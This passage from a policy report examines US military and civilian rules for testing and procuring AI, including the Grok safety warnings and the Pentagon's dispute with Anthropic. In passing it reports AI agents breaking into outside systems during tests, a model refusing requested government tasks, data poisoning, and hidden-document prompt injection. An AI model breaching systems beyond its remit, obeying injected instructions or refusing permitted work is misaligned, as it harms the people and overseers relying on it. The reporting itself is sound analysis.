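The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. For system safety, it refers to MIL-STD-882E, which sets no maximum acceptable risk either. Officials accepted the Osprey's clutch and gearbox risks under that standard.

The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the drone before formal development begins. The Army may not field it until the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman approve it again and the Under Secretary for acquisition also approves it. The testing statutes are weaker in this respect because they require only a finished test and a report.

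The rule has several exemptions. If the drone attacked only tanks that a soldier had selected, it would be "semi-autonomous" and would not need the senior review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack are also exempt if they fire at objects and not at people. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or software that is not part of a weapon.

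The last exclusion matters most for today's AI. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that US Central Command used the AI model Claude, through the Maven targeting system, to produce and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran. If officers then chose which targets to strike, the weapons were at most semi-autonomous, and the directive would not have required a senior review, however heavily the officers relied on the model's list.

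The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) knew of none by early 2023 either, and considered it unclear who decides whether a weapon needs the review. A defense official would not discuss individual weapons. Perhaps no program had met the conditions for review, or those that did got waivers. Either way, outsiders had no case from which to judge whether the review would stop an unsafe weapon.

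### The Pentagon's ethical principles

In February 2020, the Secretary of Defense adopted five principles for military AI, whether or not it is part of a weapon. AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. "Reliable", the principle closest to a test requirement, means that an AI system has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that the department tests its safety and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.

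That principle suits a program that finds vehicles in photographs better than it suits a general-purpose chatbot. The same chatbot may draft emails and summarize intelligence reports, and testing it on emails reveals little about how well it summarizes intelligence reports. To apply the principle, the buyer would have to list the uses it intends to allow and test each one.

The Pentagon built a program called Responsible AI around the principles. A 2021 memorandum set out six "tenets" to guide it, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on October 14, 2026, describes the program as the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, with the goal of speeding its adoption. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the department's adoption of AI and also oversees Responsible AI. This oversight is much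 less independent than the arrangement Congress created for weapons, where DOT&E has no responsibility for fielding anything.

The principles contain no pass mark and no rule for what happens to a system that falls short. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, made a similar point about the tenets in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026): "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day."

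The staff who buy software may also have trouble finding these rules. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an imaginary AI program and an imaginary ordinary software program through the planning documents and decisions in the Pentagon's software purchasing route. The guidance was good on cybersecurity and delivering software in stages, but weak or missing on managing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it, and handling gradual declines in performance. Supplementary documents filled some of these gaps, but program offices had to work out for themselves how to apply them. Because the programs were imaginary, the study can identify gaps in the guidance but can't show that a real office overlooked anything.

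### Civilian agencies

For the rest of the government, the main rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the President. OMB issued two memoranda in April 2025, after President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI. GAO describes their purpose as guiding agencies "in accelerating the use and acquisition of AI."

The first, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as who receives a disability benefit. The agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, and make sure that a person can intervene. It must also offer a way to appeal and take account of feedback from users and the public. If the supplier will not reveal how a model works, the agency must still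 test it, for instance by sending it queries and checking the answers.

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply with the required practices. Neither the weapons-testing statutes nor the Pentagon's AI principles impose this duty. But the agency judges its own compliance. Its chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI, can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report waivers to OMB.

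Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply. It is unclear how many systems they stopped at the deadline or how many waivers they granted. Those numbers would be the best available evidence of whether the duty to stop has any effect. But a low number of stopped systems would be hard to interpret, because agencies might have brought their systems up to standard or decided that few of them were high-impact.

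The memorandum does not cover AI in "national security systems", a legal category that includes intelligence, troop command and weapons systems. It therefore applies to the Pentagon's payroll software but not its targeting software, and the duty to stop does not apply where a failure could kill the most people. The Pentagon is also exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other agencies must submit, as GAO noted in a study of generative AI.

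The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing and also excludes national security systems. Under it, contracts should let the agency test and monitor the AI and should require the supplier to support the minimum practices for high-impact uses. Agencies should also avoid depending on one supplier, for example by making sure they can move their data elsewhere. The weapons record suggests that having more than one option is important for safety, since the Pentagon found it easiest to refuse a product when it had an alternative.

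GAO found that four agencies, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, did not require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases. These agencies may be slow to learn which contract terms work, and could miss good terms on testing that another office had already worked out.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon set out its current approach on January 9, 2026, in three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for contractors, describes them as an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. Three parts of the AI strategy directly concern safety.

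#### The board that can waive tests

The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board's targets include testing. In a speech quoted by Air University, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

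For a fighter aircraft, the board could not waive the main testing requirements, because Congress wrote them into law. But those laws apply mostly to major weapon programs, and a subscription to a commercial AI model is unlikely to be one. Nearly every testing rule for such a purchase is non-statutory, so the board could waive it. Directive 3000.09 is also not a statute, although it has its own waiver procedure. It is unclear which testing rules, if any, the board has waived so far.

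The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, now has several conflicting roles. The barrier-removal team works in his office, and the CDAO has reported to him since August 2025. Under Directive 3000.09, he also oversees standards for the developmental testing of autonomous weapons and is one of the three officials who approve them before development. Some analysts feared that moving the CDAO would bury its work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move lets the office concentrate on delivering AI. Both views could be right, since an office that concentrates on delivery may well pay less attention to oversight.

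#### Thirty days to deploy a new model

The strategy also sets a goal of putting each new frontier model into use within 30 days of its public release. An aircraft could not be put into use that quickly, but a model is much easier to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Those trials could take years with an aircraft, while a computer might put 30,000 questions to a model in a day.

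Thirty days is much tighter for an operational test, because testers would need to find ordinary users, give them realistic work and watch how they respond when the model is wrong. Kane and Chaudhry worry in particular about users who defer too readily to well-worded recommendations with precise coordinates. A large set of automated questions would not reveal this problem, because the problem depends on the people using the model.

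#### "Any lawful use"

AI companies usually have usage policies that forbid certain applications of their models. The strategy requires the department's AI contracts to include an "any lawful use" term, which bars suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows. According to GAO, Responsible AI now includes using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." The strategy also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary purchasing criterion but doesn't define it.

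The case for the term is that a government answerable to voters should decide how its military uses a tool, and that commanders should not have to consult a company's policy during an operation. The term does not make a model less reliable, but it prevents a supplier from prohibiting a use that it knows its model handles badly. The supplier can only warn the buyer, who is then solely responsible for ruling out the unsafe use. The buyer's own tests therefore matter more, but the same strategy makes them easier to waive.

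#### The case for speed

The Department of War's strategy memorandum (2026) starts from President Trump's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI and argues that AI will transform warfare. Hegseth was blunter in a January speech at SpaceX, where he called it unacceptable that the department worked on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". He said that military AI would be a race and that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the harm from models that do not always do what people intend.

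This argument is stronger for AI than for most weapons because models go out of date quickly. If a supplier releases a better model every four months and testing takes three months, troops have the newest model for only one month in four. With a 30-day test, they would have it for about three. They would still have the previous model during testing, so how much the delay matters depends on how much better the new model is at the work they do.

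The earlier Responsible AI plan made nearly the opposite argument, that people adopt AI faster when they have grounds to trust it. Kane and Chaudhry agree, although they also think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were long overdue for removal. In their view, if no one has mapped how a model fails, operators will learn to distrust it and work around it. They also point out that the department missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so removing barriers has not been enough to deliver everything on time.

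Hegseth's comparison of risks also leaves out how the risks vary between uses. An error in a draft email does little harm and someone will probably notice it, which is a good reason to skip a long test, but an error in a target list can kill people before anyone notices it.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which applies a similar policy to national security AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that the memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and deploying new models within about a month. One of its four pillars is "assurance", which means ensuring that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and complies with law and policy.

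This goes further than the January strategy in naming the qualities a safe system should have. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum did not identify an office to provide assurance or direct any money to it. The deployment deadline is therefore much more concrete than the safety requirement, and an official who cannot meet both will probably prioritize the deadline.

### What Congress has done

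Congress has so far legislated more about how to assess military AI than about what should happen when a system does badly. The defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, told the Pentagon to form a team by June 2026 that would develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. The framework could be valuable, but under the 30-day policy the department may adopt many models before the framework is ready.

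The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would do more. The text that the Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, with specific criteria for testing, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also create a repository for reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and ban the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It still urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

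If the review were written into law, the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. Enforcement could still be weak, because the bill would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions, while the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A repository of near misses might help more than it seems, because the Osprey's clutch failed repeatedly in flight for years before the program limited how long crews could use the part.

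*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. The bill was apparently still not law when the Senate Appropriations Committee wrote *Defense, 2027*, an undated summary of a spending bill, since the summary refers to the defense bill by its Senate bill number. The AI provisions could change or disappear when the two chambers agree on a final text.

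The table groups the rules by legal status. The Barrier Removal Board's power, at least as written, covers the Pentagon rules that are not statutes.

| Rule | Statute? | What must be shown | Who judges | If it is not shown | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-testing laws | Yes | A completed realistic test, for major programs | DOT&E | No full-rate production until the test is done and reported | Congress; the Secretary, for live fire tests |
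| Fiscal 2026 defense act | Yes | To be set by a framework due in June 2027 | A Pentagon team | Depends on the framework | Congress |
| Senate bill for fiscal 2027 | Proposed | Human control and realistic testing of autonomous weapons | Senior officials and DOT&E | No approval | Depends on the final text |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | "Sufficient confidence" from realistic tests | Three senior officials, twice | No development or fielding | Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need |
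| Ethical principles and tenets | No | General qualities such as reliability | Mostly the unit using the AI | Nothing specified | Secretary of Defense |
| M-25-21 | No | Minimum practices for high-impact AI | The agency itself | The agency must stop using it | The agency's chief AI officer, in writing |
| M-25-22 | No | Contract terms that allow testing and monitoring | The agency itself | Nothing specific | OMB |
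| NSPM-11 | No | AI that is reliable and controllable | No office named | Nothing specific | The President |

### How the Pentagon follows its own principles

For its October 2026 review of military AI, GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the five military services, about one project each. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February.

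Nine of the ten organizations had established oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news blog's summary of the review. The answers about individual projects were less reassuring. NPR reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

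Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey does not show that 40 percent of military AI ignores the tenets. But the officials were describing their own projects to an auditor and had reason to make them look good, so these ten projects probably follow the tenets no better than the survey suggests.

The CDAO had authority to fill ten Responsible AI posts to help them, but had filled only three by February 2026. It told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the others while it reorganized. With 378 uses, that is 126 per staff member, whereas DOT&E, after its own cuts, has about four programs per authorized post. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Responsible AI staff mainly provide guidance and leave the projects to the services. Still, officials told GAO that more access to people who know the guidelines would help in applying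 them.

The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had other priorities, such as a set of tools for generative AI. Officials from four organizations said they ran into problems during those months that they would have liked to discuss with others. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still incomplete. The Air Force also said it could not learn enough about the data and algorithms behind its suppliers' proprietary models. More staff would not solve this problem, which makes the "traceable" principle hard to follow for any model the military buys without seeing how it works.

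GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter, with defined responsibilities and a meeting schedule, and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed by email to both recommendations but had not carried them out by October 22, only eight days after the review appeared. GAO had previously recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but had provided nothing further by September 2025. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out its earlier recommendations on AI.

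## What agencies did when AI systems drew safety warnings

Officials can waive most of the safety rules for AI, so the rules alone are not enough to predict how an agency will respond to a warning. A few recent cases give some evidence, and the most detailed involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Several government offices raised concerns about Grok between 2024 and early 2026, but the Pentagon agreed in February 2026 to use it on classified systems. That same month, the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic, which makes Claude, because Anthropic wanted to limit how the military used its model.

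### Grok: what the evaluators found

The National Security Agency, the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications, conducted a classified review of several AI models in November 2024. It found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). The newspaper's sources, unnamed people familiar with the review, said it deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

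The same article reports that the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, declined to pursue any use of Grok during the Biden administration. Officials had trouble tracing the data used to train it and thought its guardrails were weak. They also thought xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses).

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, tested Grok separately. In August 2025 it opened USAi, a website where federal employees can try models from different companies. In FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, says the agency approves models "based on their passing of these evaluation sets" and that a safety board considers the results. This process is closer to a pass mark than anything in the Pentagon's AI principles.

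A GSA team later wrote a critical report on Grok and circulated it to senior officials. The report, quoted in The Wall Street Journal, said Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations." Without extra filters, Grok too readily complied with harmful requests. A buyer might be able to reduce that problem by adding filters, but they would help less against data poisoning, in which false or manipulated data corrupts what a model learns. Government reviewers told the newspaper that Grok was more susceptible to data poisoning than other models.

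The Pentagon's responsible AI team also objected. Its chief, Matthew Johnson, and his staff sent memos up the chain of command describing Grok's safety problems and questioning whether it met government ethics standards.

### Grok: what the buyers did

In July 2025, eight months after the NSA review, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A former Pentagon contracting official said xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months, according to a September letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2025).

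Also that July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed a code update. GSA launched USAi the next month without Grok, and *Wired* reported that xAI had also lost a planned deal with the agency because of the remarks. GSA told FedScoop that it was still evaluating models and that a model's absence did not necessarily mean it had been excluded.

In September GSA made the deal after all, announcing that any federal agency could use Grok for 42 cents until March 2027 (GSA 2025). Particle's *GSA Clears xAI’s Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal*, a news aggregator's summary, says that GSA's safety testing had found Grok 4 suitable. But Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*, another aggregator's summary, says that GSA still kept the model off USAi after the deal because safety testing was continuing. GSA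 may have required more evidence for its own platform than for a product it offered to others.

In January 2026, regulators in several countries began investigating Grok because users had made it produce sexualized images of women and children. The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Lawmakers objected in a February 9 letter published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026). Two weeks later, the Pentagon had an agreement to use Grok on classified systems, as a defense official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*. xAI had agreed to allow "any lawful use" of Grok.

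Johnson stepped down in mid-February. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that he left partly because safety had become an afterthought in the rush to expand AI. Johnson did not confirm this, but referred the newspaper to a post in which he praised his team and wrote that it had faced "impossible situations".

Much of this account depends on people who would not give their names. The table shows the basis for each part.

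| Event | Basis |
|---|---|
| NSA review, November 2024 | Unnamed people familiar with it; the review is classified |
| CDAO's earlier refusal to use Grok | Unnamed people |
| Pentagon contract, July 2025 | Public |
| Grok's absence from USAi | Visible on the website; GSA commented on it |
| GSA's 42-cent agreement | GSA's announcement |
| GSA's critical report | Quoted in the press; unnamed people described its circulation |
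| Responsible AI team's memos | Unnamed people |
| Johnson's departure | His own post; unnamed people gave the reason |
| Agreement for classified use | One unnamed defense official, on behalf of the buyer |

The purchases are the best-documented part of this account, and the Pentagon's internal warnings are the least. The GSA report is a written document, though, and Grok's continued absence from USAi is consistent with what the unnamed people said about it.

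#### The case for using Grok anyway

The Pentagon and GSA both defended their decisions. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and would deploy Grok on GenAI.mil very soon. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said GSA had rigorously evaluated xAI's models and followed its established procedures. In these statements, neither official addressed the specific faults.

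Two arguments support the Pentagon's decision better than those statements do. The NSA completed its review before xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4, so some of its findings may have been out of date by 2026. This argument doesn't apply to the newer GSA report. Officials also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A model that complies too readily with harmful requests may be better at that job. A buyer could reasonably approve Grok for war games and forbid it for intelligence reports. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's agreement limits Grok's use in this way.

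The Pentagon also had a bargaining reason to reach an agreement with xAI. Claude was then the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, and Hegseth was about to meet Anthropic's chief executive to demand that the company drop its limits. The agreement gave him an alternative supplier, though perhaps a weak one. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at a think tank, told the *Journal* he did not think xAI's model and Claude were "peers in performance" across everything the military needed.

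#### What happened next

GSA's warning reached the White House, and chief of staff Susie Wiles called a senior xAI executive about it, according to The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster*, which summarizes the *Journal*'s reporting. GSA officials had been told to put xAI's logo on USAi. At the end of February, USAi displayed the logo but did not offer xAI's model.

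On March 15 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask whether the Pentagon had put Grok through any test and evaluation, and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems that GSA, the NSA and Johnson's team had found (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). She also asked what would stop Grok from contributing to targeting errors. She requested answers by March 30, but it is unclear whether she received any. The answers would show whether the Pentagon had ignored the warnings or had accepted the risk after taking precautions.

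Some critics, including J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen, think the government was obliged to stop using Grok. In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch argues that under federal guidance, agencies are expected to reassess an AI system when new evidence of risk appears, and to suspend it if they cannot reduce the risk enough. He adds that a suspension would need no new law and would not presume wrongdoing by xAI.

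Branch is right that agencies had the authority to suspend Grok, but it is more doubtful that they were required to. The duty to stop in OMB's memorandum M-25-21 applies only to "high-impact" uses, and summarizing a report usually isn't one. The duty also wouldn't cover Grok on the Pentagon's classified networks. Branch also argues that other chatbots' flaws don't excuse Grok's. Buyers do need to compare products, but the comparison counted against Grok, because the NSA reportedly found problems with Grok that it did not find with its competitors.

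Civilian agencies have made little use of Grok. According to a summary by AIChief, Reuters examined more than 400 federal uses of AI whose records named a supplier, and only three, less than 1 percent, named Grok or xAI. If the records are the annual inventory of AI uses, they leave out the Pentagon. Agencies may have preferred other models or adopted them earlier, so the low figure does not show that the safety warnings worked. The price of 42 cents gave them no financial reason to avoid Grok or to keep using it.

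### Two military software cases

The Navy and the Army each ran into trouble with new software in 2025, and each responded at least partly to the problem.

In July 2025 the Navy tested drone boats from two companies, Saronic and BlackSea, off California. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters, which obtained video of the collision, reported in August that a support boat had capsized in a separate test a few weeks earlier when the drone boat it was towing suddenly accelerated. The captain was thrown into the water and rescued. Reuters' sources blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error.

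The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. The Navy's wider effort to acquire drone boats continued. Pausing the contract was a milder step than canceling the program, but it came more quickly than the response in most of the weapons programs.

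A team of companies led by Anduril was building the Army a prototype command network, called Next Generation Command and Control, to give commanders data and software tools, including AI, on one system. On September 5, 2025, the Army's chief technology officer wrote in a memo that the prototype was "very high risk". The Army could not control which users saw which data, monitor what they did, or confirm that the software was secure.

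Breaking Defense and Reuters reported on the memo in October. The Army's chief information officer said the memo had helped the Army find and address the weaknesses, and Anduril said it described an outdated version. The Army continued the program while making repairs. This was reasonable for a prototype, since an early review is meant to find faults before wide use. But the assurance that the repairs worked came from the Army and its supplier, which both wanted the program to continue.

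### The Anthropic dispute

The Anthropic case is different because Claude had not failed a test. The Pentagon had examined and approved both the company and its model, then rejected the limits Anthropic placed on the model's use.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon certified Claude at the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified work. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also tested each new version of Claude before the military used it. The court found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

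#### What each side wanted

Anthropic's usage policy for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was a safety warning from the supplier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The Pentagon could in principle have tested that claim. The company's objection to surveillance was partly about law and values, which no test of the model could settle. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

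Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company, made the security argument in a March 2 memo. He described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation. Michael also said that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two limits if the Pentagon called to ask.

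In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, makes the argument more carefully. Thayer (2026) writes that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but a military that depends on a supplier faces real uncertainty if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But Anthropic could not enforce its limits. According to the court, they were purely contractual, and the company could not see how the military used Claude, or change or shut down a model after delivery.

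#### What the Pentagon did

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace Claude, a task defense officials had admitted would be very difficult. GSA suspended Claude from the USAi website the same day, within hours and without any new safety finding, although it had spent months evaluating Grok for the site.

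Hegseth signed a formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here." In April, the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, for cybersecurity.

#### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

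In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic did not fit the definition, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing official policy. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He produced no analysis of less drastic measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

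Lin noted that the government's explanation had changed. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. When it became clear that the company lacked the access to do this, the government argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so the only difference was its distrust of the company.

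Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had violated the separation of powers. She also ruled for five agencies on one claim because the record did not show that they had made a final decision to drop Claude. She said that the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on September 25 under a 2018 procurement security law. It held, two to one, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's reasoning that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, rather than because of the company's views on regulating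 AI.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

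The two courts were partly discussing different technical problems. Lin was right that Anthropic could not switch Claude off inside a military network, but the appeals court was also right that a model can refuse a task because of how its maker trained it, without anyone intervening. Lin's order describes only one refusal in detail. It occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

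A buyer can also test for refusals by giving the military version several thousand realistic tasks and counting how many it refuses. Changing the contract would not have removed a refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model, and the "any lawful use" term does not guarantee that another supplier's model will comply when needed.

#### Where the case stands

After the two rulings, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run for it, but the ban across all agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic were blocked. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

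The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The prediction was based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and the judges have been cautious in this one. In April they refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while they reviewed it, because they did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

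The dispute shows that the Pentagon will act quickly against a supplier it depends on when it cares enough about a contract term. It was prepared to give up, within months, the only AI model on its classified systems. It had considered the xAI agreement an adequate partial substitute, despite the warnings about Grok.

The case may also discourage other suppliers from raising safety concerns. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The risk of similar losses gives other suppliers less reason to write "not ready for this use" into a contract. They could still give the same warning without making it a condition of sale, and the appeals court's reasoning depends on the difference between a warning and a condition.

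### After the 2026 break-ins

In mid-2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It is unclear whether any federal agency suspended or changed a purchase as a result. Hegseth had already ordered the exclusion of Anthropic in February, for other reasons.

In a late August ruling, Judge Lin described the government as still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. This is weak evidence that the incidents had little effect on purchasing, because most of the contacts she cited took place in April. An agency could also have left the contract unchanged but responded in ways outsiders would not see, such as restricting an AI agent's network access or asking the supplier for a new test.

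## Whether the weapons record predicts how AI will be bought

The weapons record covers decades and hundreds of programs, while the evidence on AI comes from a few recent cases. The weapons record can help predict how governments will buy AI only where AI buyers are in a similar position to weapons buyers. In some ways, buyers can refuse an AI model more easily than a weapon. But a safety requirement is harder to enforce for AI, mainly because it is harder to tell whether a model meets it.

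### Why an AI model is easier to refuse

The Pentagon already has several AI suppliers, which makes enforcement more likely, since troops had workable substitutes for all three of the terminated weapons. In May 2026 it signed agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Some of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so there are fewer than eight rival models. On unclassified networks, users can choose among three models (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Having several suppliers helps less when every model has the same fault. If instructions hidden in a document can mislead all of them, the agency's only real alternative is to do the work without AI.

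Enforcement is also more likely because the Pentagon commits little money to any one model in advance. Its four AI contracts of 2025 each allowed it to spend up to $200 million but did not require it to spend that much. An agency that pays for a model month by month has no half-finished purchase to complete, unlike the buyer of the $10 billion weapon in the earlier example.

Replacing a model is also relatively quick. On March 6, 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by September 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On September 10, Emil Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).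 Work on the Maven targeting system had moved months earlier. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and had reason to make the change sound easy. He said users liked the newer ChatGPT better and found Grok faster, but that does not show that either is as accurate as Anthropic's models. Still, six or seven months is very fast compared with replacing the KC-135 tanker, which may still be flying in 2050.

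A supplier can sometimes correct a model with an update in days or weeks, while the Osprey fleet won't get its new gears until 2033. A buyer who expects a quick repair loses little by refusing the product until the repair arrives. But the buyer may also accept the product now because it expects a quick repair, as the Pentagon did with the F-35's TR-3 software. Updates can also break functions that used to work, so someone has to test the model again. Easy updates probably make enforcement slightly more likely overall.

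### Why a safety requirement is harder to enforce

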